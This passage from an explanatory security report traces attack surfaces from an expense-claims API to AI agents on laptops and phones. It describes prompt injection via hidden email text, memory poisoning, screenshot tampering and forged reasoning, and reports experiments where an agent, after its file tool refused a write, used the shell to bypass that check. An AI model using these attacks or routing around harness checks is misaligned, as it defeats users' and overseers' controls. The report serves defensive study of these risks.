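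Developers who list only the familiar kinds of entry point will also probably miss some. In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli examined 810 vulnerability reports and 634 catalogued types of weakness, and identified 254 attack surface components that were new to the research literature. Their categories are broader than Manadhata and colleagues', though, because they include attackers' targets and mechanisms of attack as well as entry points.

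### Bounded does not mean safe

OWASP publishes a list of the ten main security risks for APIs. The latest edition dates from 2023, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* All ten could affect the expense-claims service:

| OWASP risk | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Broken object level authorization | An employee changes the claim number in a request and reads a colleague's claim |
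| 2. Broken authentication | The service accepts an expired token |
| 3. Broken object property level authorization | An employee sets a field that only managers should set |
| 4. Unrestricted resource consumption | A caller uploads receipts until the storage is full |
| 5. Broken function level authorization | An auditor with read-only access corrects a claim |
| 6. Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows | A script submits thousands of false claims that staff must sort out |
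| 7. Server-side request forgery | A caller makes the service fetch a page from the company's private network |
| 8. Security misconfiguration | Error messages reveal which software the service runs |
| 9. Improper inventory management | An old version of the service stays online after everyone has forgotten it |
| 10. Unsafe consumption of APIs | The service accepts a false exchange rate |

The order reflects expert judgment more than measurement. Invicti's *What’s missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* explains that OWASP asked for data but received too little for a useful statistical analysis, so the project team studied security incidents instead.

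Three of the ten risks (numbers 1, 3 and 5) concern authorization, and a schema gives little protection against them. A request for claim 1043 has the same form whether or not the claim belongs to the caller. Sahin and colleagues point out that OpenAPI has no way to express who may access what, so a company can have a complete list of endpoints and types but no record of who may see which claim. Error responses can also reveal which claim numbers are in use, if the service answers "forbidden" for a colleague's claim and "not found" for one that doesn't exist.

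Forgotten endpoints make the list less reliable. Chandramouli and Butcher distinguish shadow APIs, which developers build for purposes such as debugging but never properly document, from zombie APIs, which remain in place after a newer system replaces them. Zombie APIs tend to miss later security updates.

Sahin and colleagues looked for undeclared endpoints by asking the service which verbs it accepts for each path in the specification, then trying any verb that the specification leaves out. They tested eight APIs that security trainers had made vulnerable on purpose and found about 21 such endpoints in four of them. Because this method starts from declared paths, it would miss a debugging page at an undeclared address. Researchers have rarely studied mistakes in specifications. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (2026) notes that earlier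 comparisons of testing tools kept the specifications fixed and did not examine the effect of faults in them.

Injection flaws let a caller produce effects that the developers never wrote code for. Suppose the developers had declared the currency as "text of up to 100 characters" and pasted it into a database command. A caller could then send "EUR" followed by a command of their own. The request would satisfy the schema, and the database would run the additional command. In Howard and colleagues' terms, the database provides an eval function and the request is a carrier. The list of 30 currency codes prevents this attack, but developers can't restrict every field so tightly. Database commands with fixed wording protect more generally, and the service account limits the damage if a developer forgets to use one.

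To test for injection flaws, Sahin and colleagues added to each text field a command telling the database to wait five seconds. If a request that normally took less than two seconds took more than five, the database had run the command. The test worked on an example they had built for the purpose, but found no injection flaws in the eight vulnerable APIs or the 36 existing ones. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* notes that OWASP had already dropped injection from its API list in 2023 and added server-side request forgery.

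The researchers ran the tool on each of the 36 existing APIs ten times, for an hour each time. Together, the new tests found more than 300 distinct faults, though not every run found all of them. They found no missed authorization checks, which are among the most serious faults on the researchers' list. This is only weak evidence that such faults are rare, because just 15 of the 36 APIs required users to log in. The tool can also miss faults. In an earlier experiment, the researchers excluded endpoints that let the tool change its own login details, and they found a missed authorization check in one of the deliberately vulnerable APIs. They did not exclude those endpoints in the new experiment, and the tool missed the fault. Some of the faults the tool looks for do not harm security, such as telling a logged-in user to log in again when the user actually lacks permission.

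Server-side request forgery lets a caller use one declared input to reach many undeclared places. Suppose the company lets employees supply a link to a receipt instead of uploading a file. The handler fetches whatever is at that address from inside the company's network, where it can usually reach more than an outside caller can. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives a similar example, in which an endpoint for fetching images lets a caller extract data from a company's intranet. The schema doesn't block such a request, because the payroll server's address is a valid web address. The developers wrote the fetching code in advance, but the caller chooses the address. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. The company could accept links only to a few named receipt providers, or go back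 to uploads.

Other companies' APIs are entry points too. If an attacker breaks into the exchange-rate company, the "rate" that comes back could contain a database command. *API10:2023 Unsafe Consumption of APIs* advises developers to distrust such data as they distrust input from users. The handler should check that the rate is a positive number in a plausible range. That would stop the database command, but a rate wrong by 5% would probably get through. The company would then pay the wrong amount on every foreign claim until somebody noticed.

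### A language model behind an API

A language model served through an API is bounded in some of these senses but not others. In the simplest version, one endpoint accepts text and returns text. A reviewer can easily list the endpoint but learns very little from its declared type, because a question, a contract and an order to ignore all previous instructions all fit the same schema. No one wrote the possible replies in advance either, because the model's behavior comes from training rather than from a handler that a reviewer can read.

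The effects are still limited because the service does nothing with the model's output except return it to the caller. If an attacker gets the model to write "delete all claims", the service returns that text and deletes no claims.

The caller's program determines what happens next. Suppose the expense-claims service sends the text of each receipt to a model and asks for one of six categories, such as travel or meals. An employee could add a line to a bar bill telling the model to answer "travel". The handler can reject any reply that isn't one of the six categories, which restores a declared type, but it can't detect that "travel" is the wrong answer. If the handler instead pasted the reply into a database command, the employee might be able to run commands through the model. Ordinary APIs have a similar problem with malicious scripts. Sahin and colleagues note that an API can store a script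 without being at risk itself, but the script may run if a badly written website later displays it.

The reply is also an exit point. If developers include confidential instructions or other employees' claims in the text they send, the model may repeat them to whoever reads the reply. As with other APIs, a thief with a stolen key can use the model at the company's expense, and developers can run up large bills by accident. Chandramouli and Butcher describe such accidental overuse as a common problem for organizations that adopt AI, and recommend rate limits, quotas and spending controls.

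Tools that run on the provider's servers begin to remove the bound. Several model providers offer web search, page fetching or code execution this way. The caller may only have to change one setting, and still sends one request and gets one reply. But in between, the model may read pages that neither the caller nor the provider chose in advance. The specification declares the tool but can't list these pages, and any of them could contain an indirect prompt injection. Fetching a page can also leak data, because the model can put part of the conversation into the address it requests, which the website's owner can read.

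How much of the attack surface stays bounded depends on the tool. Searching a fixed collection of company documents adds entry points that someone could still list. Running code in a sandbox with no network connection adds effects but confines them to the sandbox. Reading and sending email from a user's account adds both entry points and effects on other people.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) ranks "excessive agency" third in its latest list of risks for applications built on language models. This means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Unlike the API list, this ranking uses data from thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said excessive agency was the risk where the experts' views most clearly matched the incident data. Zenity supports the project, however, and has a commercial interest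 in the subject.

A company that only needs receipts sorted into categories can leave the provider's tools off. If it needs the model to look up a hotel's prices, it can allow fetching from a few named sites. If the model can open any page on the web, nobody can list the entry points beforehand, and the same is true of an agent that files the taxi claim from the employee's own computer.

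## What becomes an entry point when an agent reads files, web pages and screens?

Suppose the employee stops using the phone app and asks an agent on a laptop to "file my expenses for last week's trip". The agent can run shell commands, open files and mail, use the browser and take screenshots. With the app, the employee picked out the amount, date, currency and receipt, and the gateway checked each of them against a schema. The agent has to find these values itself, so it reads anything that might contain them:

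| What the agent reads | Why it reads it | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Email bodies | To find bookings and receipts | Anyone who knows the employee's address |
| Receipts | To get amounts and dates | The taxi firm or hotel, or someone posing as one |
| File names | To find receipts in the downloads folder | Whoever named the file before sending it |
| Web pages | To check the hotel's invoice and the expenses policy | The site's owner, its advertisers, anyone who can post a review there |
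| Screenshots | To fill in the claim form | Any program with something on the screen, and anyone whose message appears as a notification |
| Command output | To search folders and convert files | The authors of the files and programs involved |
| Tool descriptions | To know which tools exist and how to call them | The tool's developer, or someone who has tampered with the description |
| Installed extensions | To follow a set procedure for expenses | A third-party developer |
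| Saved notes | To recall the employee's number and preferences | The agent itself, drawing on anything it read earlier |

Of everything the agent reads, only the request is certain to come from the employee. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a stream of observations "mixed-trust by default", because the user's wishes, harmless content and an attacker's text can all arrive together.

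An attacker needs only a little text. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which someone opened an issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub with a specially worded title. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. A file name can hold about as much text as an issue title.

Saved notes are harder to trace to their source. Suppose a hotel's email in March states that the company now sends all its invoices to a certain address, and the agent saves this as a useful fact. In June the agent reads the note as one of its own records, with nothing to show that it came from a stranger. An attacker may not need to send an email. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which a person without permission to edit an agent's memory plants false records there by asking the agent ordinary-looking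 questions. The agent later retrieves those records while working for somebody else.

### How text in an email can redirect the agent

Suppose the hotel's email also contains a line in white type on a white background, telling the reader to upload the whole receipts folder to a "verification" site before filing a claim. The employee never sees this line. The agent handles the email as follows:

1. The model requests the email, and the harness fetches it.
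2. The harness adds the email to the message list with a label, called a role, that marks it as a tool result. Other roles mark the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own output.
3. A library function joins all the messages into one string, with markers between them, and divides the string into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
4. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and calculates the next token from the whole sequence. It repeats this until it has produced a reply or a tool call.
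5. If the result is a tool call, the harness runs it.

In step 4, the model processes the planted line together with the employee's request. The harness can't simply leave the email out, because the email also contains the hotel bill.

Role labels offer some protection. A well-written library prevents text inside an email from passing as a genuine marker, so the label stays accurate. But developers can only train the model to give less weight to text with a tool label, and no separate mechanism stops that text from affecting the next tool call. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), role labels and delimiters are useful engineering practice but do not create a hard security boundary.

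In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much these labels affect a model internally. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the classifier couldn't learn to rely on writing style. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave those passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning when the labels were correct, and 83% when the labels were removed. When the whole conversation was labeled as user text, the average was still 85%, while the probability of the passages being user text was only 2%. The model's internal activity thus followed the style of the passages, even when the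 label contradicted it.

The gardening test used one conversation and one fairly small model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report similar results for other models and roles. They also found that this confusion predicts successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. A further experiment suggests that style is one cause of this success. The researchers forged reasoning in favor of complying with a harmful request, which succeeded 61% of the time. When they reworded the same arguments to remove the model's style, the success rate fell to 10%. The attack tests covered six models, all from OpenAI and none newer than GPT-5, so later models may behave differently.

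The label can also be wrong before the text reaches the model. Shahriar and colleagues point out that some harnesses paraphrase a user's request and put the result in the system instructions, which have the highest authority. The paraphrase then carries a more trusted label than text from a user should have.

### Can a model always tell where text came from?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical argument that no training can make the separation perfect in current designs. A model gives a word such as "approve" the same initial list of numbers whether it comes from the employee or a hotel. Suppose a detector tries to work out the source of a piece of text from the model's internal numbers alone. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

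P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text as the model represents them. It ranges from 0 (they look identical) to 1 (they never overlap). With a TV of 0.9, even the best detector would be wrong 5% of the time. This is an average over typical text, and an attacker can do better by choosing wording from the region where the two overlap.

The overlap is certain for single words, but the model then combines each word with its position and context, which could in principle separate the sources. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains at these later stages, and Ye and colleagues' measurements make this assumption plausible.

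Pant and colleagues use a narrow definition of security, which requires that decisions about tools, refusals and memory not change when only the encoding of untrusted text changes, for example from plain English to Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. The meaning of the text can still affect those decisions, so a model could meet the definition and still obey a plainly worded order in a hotel's email, as long as it obeyed the same order in every encoding. The theorem shows that developers can't guarantee even this limited property by training alone. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and they don't claim that all defenses are equally weak.

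### Any readable text can be a carrier

The terms Howard and colleagues used in 2003 to describe worms and web browsers also fit an agent. The hotel's email is a carrier, the hidden line is the executable, and the model is the eval function that interprets it.

In 2003, a carrier had to suit a particular interpreter. The oversized object in the MSHTML attack, for example, worked only on that component. Defenders could also recognize many executables by type, so blocking certain attachments worked. A language model interprets ordinary sentences, so everything listed in the table above can be a carrier. The same PDF may be harmless in a document viewer, which only displays it, but dangerous once the agent reads it. Howard and colleagues had allowed for this when they noted that different eval functions may interpret the same executable differently.

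One of their remedies is hard to reuse for agents. A company can turn off macros and still have a working word processor, but an agent that doesn't interpret text can't file a claim. However, a model is a much less reliable interpreter than MSHTML. A processor runs whatever machine code it receives, whereas a model may ignore a planted instruction or mention it to the user. Attackers have far more possible carriers for their instructions, but each is less certain to work.

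### What is new about these entry points?

Attackers could reach programs through stored data long before agents existed. Manadhata and colleagues' definition of a direct entry point already covers a routine that reads from a data store, as when an agent opens a saved note, or gets a result from another system, as when it fetches a web page. The definition therefore covers everything in the table.

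Older software also opens sources chosen at run time. A web browser opens pages its developers never heard of, and a search engine's crawler follows links from one unknown page to the next. But the crawler's code limits it to storing each page's text and collecting the links, so no wording on a page should make it send an email. The text an agent has just read can affect both what it reads next and what it does.

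In the expenses task, the hotel's email may link to a page for downloading invoices. That page may direct guests to another site for older invoices, and the agent may go there too. Nobody could have listed the second site in advance without knowing what the first page would contain. An attacker who controls the first page can therefore add entry points by choosing where it sends the agent.

An agent affects the three sets in ⟨M, C, I⟩ differently. The harness may have only a few routines for receiving data, such as those that fetch mail, open files, load pages, take screenshots and collect command output. A reviewer could list these as easily as the handlers in the expense-claims API. The untrusted data items and the outside systems that the agent will contact are much harder to list. The reviewer could write "every file the employee can open and every page on the web", which would be complete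 but would leave nothing specific to check.

### Finding the entry point after an attack

After an attack, an investigator can at least look for the source. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) defines the compromise entry point as the function call whose return value brought the malicious data into the application, and identifies it by the call's name, source file and line number. A compromise entry point is therefore one that an attacker has used, out of all the possible entry points that make up the attack surface.

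In one example, a user asks GPT-Researcher, an open-source application that gathers material and writes reports, whether Nvidia's share price is going up and gets a report containing false information. The model might have invented the information, or someone might have altered a web page or planted a false document in the application's collection. The logs rule out the first two explanations but don't show which line of code loaded the document. An automated analysis finds 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content. Using the logs to exclude irrelevant parts of the program still leaves 1,518, which would take hours to check by hand.

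Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups the calls by the kind of source they read from, such as stored documents or the web. An investigator can then search only the calls that load stored documents. In each of eight incidents across five applications, Origin narrowed the search to the one correct call. It needs a small set of labels from developers.

Origin covers only applications whose own code decides the order of steps, which Cai and colleagues note is how most existing applications work. They left out agents like OpenClaw, where the model decides at run time what to do next. Even if the method worked for the agent on the laptop, finding the call might not help much, because the harness may use a single routine to open every file. The investigator would also need a record of which file it opened. Similarly, Cai and colleagues point out that an investigator can trace a call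 to a poisoned file in a document collection only if the application logged the call's inputs.

### Which entry points have researchers studied?

Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on threats to agents and sorted the attacks in 74 of them by how they reached the agent. (The other 12 described no specific route.) Their eight "entry points" are channels, whereas Manadhata and colleagues used the term for the routines that receive data. One paper can count toward several rows:

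| Entry point | Papers | Example from the expenses task |
|---|---|---|
| User query and system prompt (two entry points) | 42 (56.8%) | The employee's request; the developer's instructions |
| Tool response | 24 | A message returned by the mail tool |
| Environment observation | 20 | A screenshot or the structure of a web page |
| Retrieved document | 17 | The expenses policy, from a searchable company collection |
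| Message from another agent | 5 | A summary from a second agent that reads receipts |
| Persistent memory | No count given | Saved notes |
| Reflection output | 0 | The agent's own review of its draft claim |

These counts measure how often researchers study each entry point, not how dangerous it is. The first row has the highest count, but on the employee's laptop it is the hardest for an outsider to use, because the employee and the developer write those messages. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that researchers favor it partly because they can test it without setting up tools, memory or a second agent. Chatbots have the same two entry points. The absence of papers on reflection doesn't mean it is safe. Only one of the 25 papers that measure agents' vulnerability covers persistent memory.

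The categories also describe how an input reaches the agent, not who wrote it. The hotel's planted line could arrive as a tool response if the agent uses the mail tool, as an environment observation if the email is open on the screen, or from memory if the agent saved it last month. A filter on the mail tool would catch only the first. Filters that examine text can also miss attacks hidden in images. Shahriar and colleagues describe a case in which researchers altered a patch of desktop wallpaper so that an agent would stray from its task when the patch happened to appear in a screenshot.

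### When the screen becomes an input

Most programs display data on the screen but don't read it back. If another program draws faint text over a calculator's window, the calculator's result doesn't change. An agent that works from screenshots takes in whatever other programs display, so their exit points become its entry points.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied this on Android phones. They tested five open-source agents that run on a PC and control a phone through Android Debug Bridge, a connection meant for developers. The agent takes a screenshot, a model chooses an action, and the PC sends the phone a tap or some text. Android has no dedicated way for an app to take commands from such an agent, so the agents reuse channels designed for debugging and accessibility. The researchers assumed that the phone's owner had already installed a malicious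 app, and gave that app seven ways to attack:

| Attack | How it works | Direction of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Faint text | The app draws nearly transparent text over the screen | Into the agent |
| Hidden corners | The app puts text in pixels behind the display's rounded corners or camera notch | Into the agent |
| Fake login page | The app covers a real login page with a copy | Into the agent, then out with the password |
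| Altered screenshot | The app changes the saved image before the PC collects it | Into the agent |
| Broadcast interception | The app receives text that the agent sends to the phone's keyboard software | Out of the agent |
| Accessibility eavesdropping | The app registers as an accessibility service and reads text as the agent enters it | Out of the agent |
| Command injection | The agent copies text from the screen into a command that the PC runs | Into the agent, then to the PC |

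The first three attacks use the screen, and the other four use the repurposed channels. Each of the five agents was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks. A screenshot is a full rectangle, but the phone's screen has rounded corners, so the corners of the screenshot are hidden from the user. On a Google Pixel 4, a line of text 12 pixels from the top has almost 80 pixels of hidden space in the corner, enough for a short command. The app had 50 to 500 milliseconds to alter a screenshot after the phone saved the file, and it checked for new files every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

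Several of these tests measured whether an attack could reach the model, not whether the model would obey it. To test faint text, Zhang and colleagues displayed the phrase "This is a line of text" and counted how often models could read it. At 2% opacity, which they consider invisible to people, all six models read it in at least 18 of 20 trials. They treated how to word a persuasive instruction as a separate problem. They also built one complete attack, against an agent called AppAgent. They used a faint notice to make the agent wait three seconds before its next screenshot, which gave the app time to plant a command in the image, and the command then ran on the PC.

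Some of these weaknesses are ordinary programming faults. Command injection worked because four of the agents pasted the model's text into a shell command. This resembles the careless database command in the expense-claims API, and developers can fix it the same way. One agent, MobA, avoided the altered-screenshot attack by sending the image straight to the PC without saving a file. The fake login page is harder to fix because Android gives these agents no trusted sign that a page is genuine.

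The expenses agent's screenshots can include other windows and pop-up messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists desktop notifications, emails, calendar events and web pages as places where attackers can plant instructions. If a stranger's chat message pops up on the employee's screen as the agent takes a screenshot, its text may enter the agent's input without the stranger installing anything.

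### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

The currency field that contained "EUR" followed by a database command was an example of SQL injection, named after the language that most databases use. Engineers solved SQL injection with parameterized queries, the fixed-wording commands described earlier. Prompt injection looks similar, which might suggest that it has an equivalent fix.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that comparing the two is dangerous. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. A database processes commands and values differently, so a parameterized query can keep a value from becoming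 a command, but a model has no such difference to enforce because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection as engineers fixed SQL injection.

David C prefers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers could fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as the receipt-fetching service in the expense-claims example, by restricting the addresses it fetches. With a model, he argues, they can only make an attack less likely and limit what it achieves.

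Recent work on training is the best evidence against being too pessimistic. *SecPO*, by Chen and colleagues, gives the trusted request and the untrusted data different roles, then trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. Each training example starts with a request and clean data, then adds an unrelated instruction to the data. The model learns to prefer the response it would have given to the clean version over one that follows the added instruction.

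An earlier defense, Meta-SecAlign, used similar examples, but its training method also kept the new model close to the original one. This is a common way to preserve a model's abilities, but here it preserved the original model's weakness as well, because the original tended to follow the inserted instructions. Chen and colleagues instead imagined an ideal model that responds to tampered data exactly as the original responds to clean data:

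π_ideal(response | tampered data) = π_original(response | clean data)

Here π is the probability that a model gives a particular response. The ideal model does not exist, but the researchers can easily calculate the right-hand side of the equation during training because they have the original model and the clean data. They can therefore train the new model toward the ideal without building it. They also trained it on stronger attacks, keeping the best of 240 attempts for each example.

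On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, attackers with 800 attempts per task succeeded against the new model in 8.8% of cases and against Meta-SecAlign in 78.8%. The new model did about as well as the original on nine tests of ordinary ability. Training can thus teach a model to separate instructions from data much more reliably, with little loss of usefulness.

But this still doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterized query does. A correctly written query will never run a value as a command, however many times an attacker tries. The trained model only tends to resist injected commands, so a patient attacker can look for exceptions. For example, Meta-SecAlign's creators reported that fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but attackers who adapted to the defense later succeeded more than 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues did test against adaptive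 attacks, which makes their result stronger, but they couldn't test against methods that nobody has invented.

Their approach also assumes that the harness can identify which inputs to trust, and that the agent should never follow instructions in the untrusted ones. But in the expenses task, the employee may ask the agent to follow the steps in an email from the finance department, so the agent must take instructions from its data. SQL's designers never faced this problem, because nobody wants a database to carry out commands found in a customer's name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says a fuller solution would require finding any new instructions in the data, then deciding which of them the agent should follow.

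Changing how models are designed might do more than training. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with memory flaws like the one in MSHTML, which arise because computers keep code and data in the same memory. Engineers took about three decades to contain those flaws by combining several defenses, including processors that block code from running in memory meant for data. Pant and colleagues note that their theorem would not apply to a model that processed trusted and untrusted text separately, or to an agent whose tool calls needed approval from a mechanism outside the model. This doesn't contradict David C, whose argument concerns current models. But processors can block all code in data memory because no program needs to run code there, whereas the agent needs the finance department's email to affect what it does.

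Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave the agent open to false information. Parameterized queries have the same limit because they don't stop a database from storing a false amount, but in the expense-claims API that amount stays in one field of one claim. An agent may use false information to decide where to go next. An email giving a false new address for the claims website contains no instruction for a filter to find, but an agent that relies on it may enter the employee's password on an attacker's site.

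## What do operating-system permissions add?

Operating-system permissions are the rights to files, programs, devices and the network that the operating system grants to an account and to the programs that account runs. On a laptop, these permissions limit the damage a false address in an email can cause, because they determine what the agent can open, change and send after reading it.

### How an agent gets its user's rights

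When the employee logs in to the laptop, the operating system starts a session under the employee's account, which it identifies by a number called a user ID. The Linux manual's *credentials(7)* explains that each new process, or running program, inherits its user and group IDs from the process that started it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these IDs to determine which files a process may open.

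If the employee starts the agent, the harness runs under the employee's user ID. When the agent converts a receipt to another format, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the conversion program, and both get the same ID. If that program then tries to open a payslip, the kernel compares the ID with the payslip's permissions and allows the access. This check is the same whether the employee, the model or a line in a hotel's email led to the request.

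The expense-claims API worked differently, because its engineers gave it a service account with only the rights it needed:

| Right | Expenses agent on the laptop | Expense-claims API |
|---|---|---|
| Files and data | Every file the employee can open, including payslips and private letters | The claims table, receipts, configuration file and log |
| Saved credentials | Passwords and access keys in any file the employee can read | Its own database login and its key for the exchange-rate company |
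| Browser sessions | Every site where the employee is logged in, such as mail or a bank | None |
| Programs | Everything installed on the laptop, and anything the agent can download or write | The code its developers wrote |
| Network | The internet and the company's internal network | The database and the exchange-rate company, if engineers block the rest |

When an employee logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie and accepts later requests that carry it. An agent using that browser can then act as the employee on that site without learning the password.

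Some operating systems ask the user before a program records the screen or opens certain folders. But an employee who uses an agent to file expenses will probably agree, because the agent needs to do both.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 that a program should start with no access and receive only what its job requires. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) contrast this principle with coding agents, which usually start with all of the user's access and then read text from strangers. They also point out that an attacker who can direct such an agent doesn't need to bring malicious software, because the ordinary programs for searching folders, copying files and contacting websites are already on the machine.

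### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a program that used its permissions for the wrong person. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. That directory also held Tymshare's billing records.

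The compiler also let its users name a file to receive debugging information. One user entered the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argued that the code that wrote the debugging file was not to blame. It was correct when written, and became wrong when the engineers gave the compiler the additional permission. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would not have protected other sensitive files in the directory. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use.

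Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's account to agents, whose two masters are the person who installed them and whatever text or tool description they last retrieved. As at Tymshare, one party chooses the target and another supplies the authority to access it. The parallel isn't exact, because Tymshare's user contributed some authority and a hotel's email contributes none.

If the model follows the hidden line in the hotel's email and tries to upload the receipts folder, the kernel lets the agent read the folder and the browser sends the files, because the employee is allowed to do both. Every permission check is correct for the employee's account. David C therefore advises developers to assess the possible impact of an injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. If one of those tools is an unrestricted shell, the attacker has most of the employee's access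 to the laptop.

Tymshare first tried to fix the compiler by letting it declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but didn't have one. Capabilities are harder to apply to the expenses agent because an employee who says "file my expenses for last week's trip" doesn't name the emails, receipts or websites involved. Somebody or something else would have to choose which capabilities to hand over.

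### Where are the checks?

Operating systems have many other mechanisms for containing a program that misuses its rights. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of these mechanisms agents have. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs. The title is a metaphor, since the agents have all of their user's rights but not the kernel's.

Pirch and colleagues had already compared the parts of agents like OpenClaw with the parts of an operating system. Li and colleagues started from standard textbooks instead, so that they would also notice what agents lack. They listed 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, such as files, networking and timekeeping, and looked for a counterpart to each in research papers and in the documentation and available source code of five agent products. They gave each mechanism one of four verdicts:

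| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent ("isomorphic") | Works in essentially the same way | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but protects only if the model cooperates or nothing takes another route | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves differently; for example, the agent can rewrite its own log | 14 |

They also labeled nine of these mechanisms "novel" because the mechanisms raise problems that operating systems never had. For example, tokens are a computing resource that also costs money, so an attacker can run up the victim's bill by making an agent waste them.

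Of the 11 equivalent mechanisms, seven are ordinary functions and only four are protections. Agents lack 9 of the 12 mechanisms for files, 5 of the 6 for networking and all 6 for limiting resource use. Li and colleagues conclude that in about three years agents acquired an operating system's functions without most of its protections.

Documentation often doesn't make clear whether code enforces a rule or the model is only instructed to follow it. The researchers therefore ran thirteen experiments, covering 25 of the mechanisms, on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each run used a new container with no internet connection. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, made the decisions in all three agents, usually with five runs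 per test.

The harness's access checks apply to individual tools, not to the whole process. With approvals switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could write there. The file tool's check runs only when the agent uses that tool. A shell command starts another process, which makes its own request to the kernel, and the kernel handles that request like any other from the user's account.

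An agent can find this route without an attacker, just by trying to finish its task. When the real model had to write the file in Gemini CLI, it used the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had rejected the write.

With approvals off, the file tools in Claude Code and Codex CLI had no such check, and the shell could also write outside the folder. But a user who turns off approvals has chosen to give up some protection. In their more restrictive modes, Codex CLI uses a kernel-enforced sandbox and Claude Code asks the user for approval.

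Agents often start sub-agents to handle part of a task, much as a process starts other processes. In all 45 runs of one experiment, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. Dividing the work didn't reduce the agents' rights, so a sub-agent whose only job is to read receipts may have the same file access as the agent that files the claim.

The experiments matched the verdicts from documentation and other sources for 16 of the 25 mechanisms, gave a more precise description for seven, and changed the verdict from missing to degraded for two. This makes the remaining verdicts more credible, but Li and colleagues didn't choose the 25 mechanisms at random, and they assigned 84 of the 116 verdicts by their own analysis alone.

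The total of 65 missing mechanisms is also a poor measure of danger. It weights debuggers and controls on network access equally, just as a plain count of entry points weights harmless and serious ones equally. It covers only protections inside the agent, so a strong sandbox around the whole agent would not change the total.

The experiments tested whether boundaries hold, not how often attackers get a model to cross them. The model sometimes compensated for a missing check. For example, the file-writing tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could overwrite changes that another program had just made to a file, but across the three agents, the model preserved those changes in all 99 valid runs by rereading the file or adding to the end of it.

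Li and colleagues tested command-line programs without their interactive interfaces and left out browser and computer-use agents. Their results apply most directly to the part of the expenses agent that runs commands and don't cover what it does with the mouse and screen.

### Every outgoing action is an exit point

The expense-claims API sends data to only a few known places. The expenses agent can send an email, fill in a form, upload a file, request a web page, save to a shared folder or run a command that contacts another computer. In Manadhata and colleagues' terms, the harness routine behind each of these actions is an exit point.

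A reviewer can list the routines, but a single routine for running shell commands can run every program on the laptop that can send data. The destinations are as hard to list as the pages the agent might read. The reviewer also can't treat every upload as suspicious, because filing a claim requires uploading receipts to a website.

Data can also leave the laptop through calls to the model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the harness sends the message list there at every step. That includes the contents of any file the agent has read into the list, even if the agent never uploads the file separately.

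Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI restrict which computers they can contact. The built-in tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address first, but a shell command in any of the three agents could reach a computer on an internal network. When the model decided what to do, it reached that computer in five of five runs in Codex CLI, one of five in Gemini CLI and none in Claude Code, where it never tried. All three agents used the same model, so Li and colleagues think each agent's instructions and tools probably explain the difference. For instance, Codex CLI has no built-in fetching tool, so the model uses the shell.

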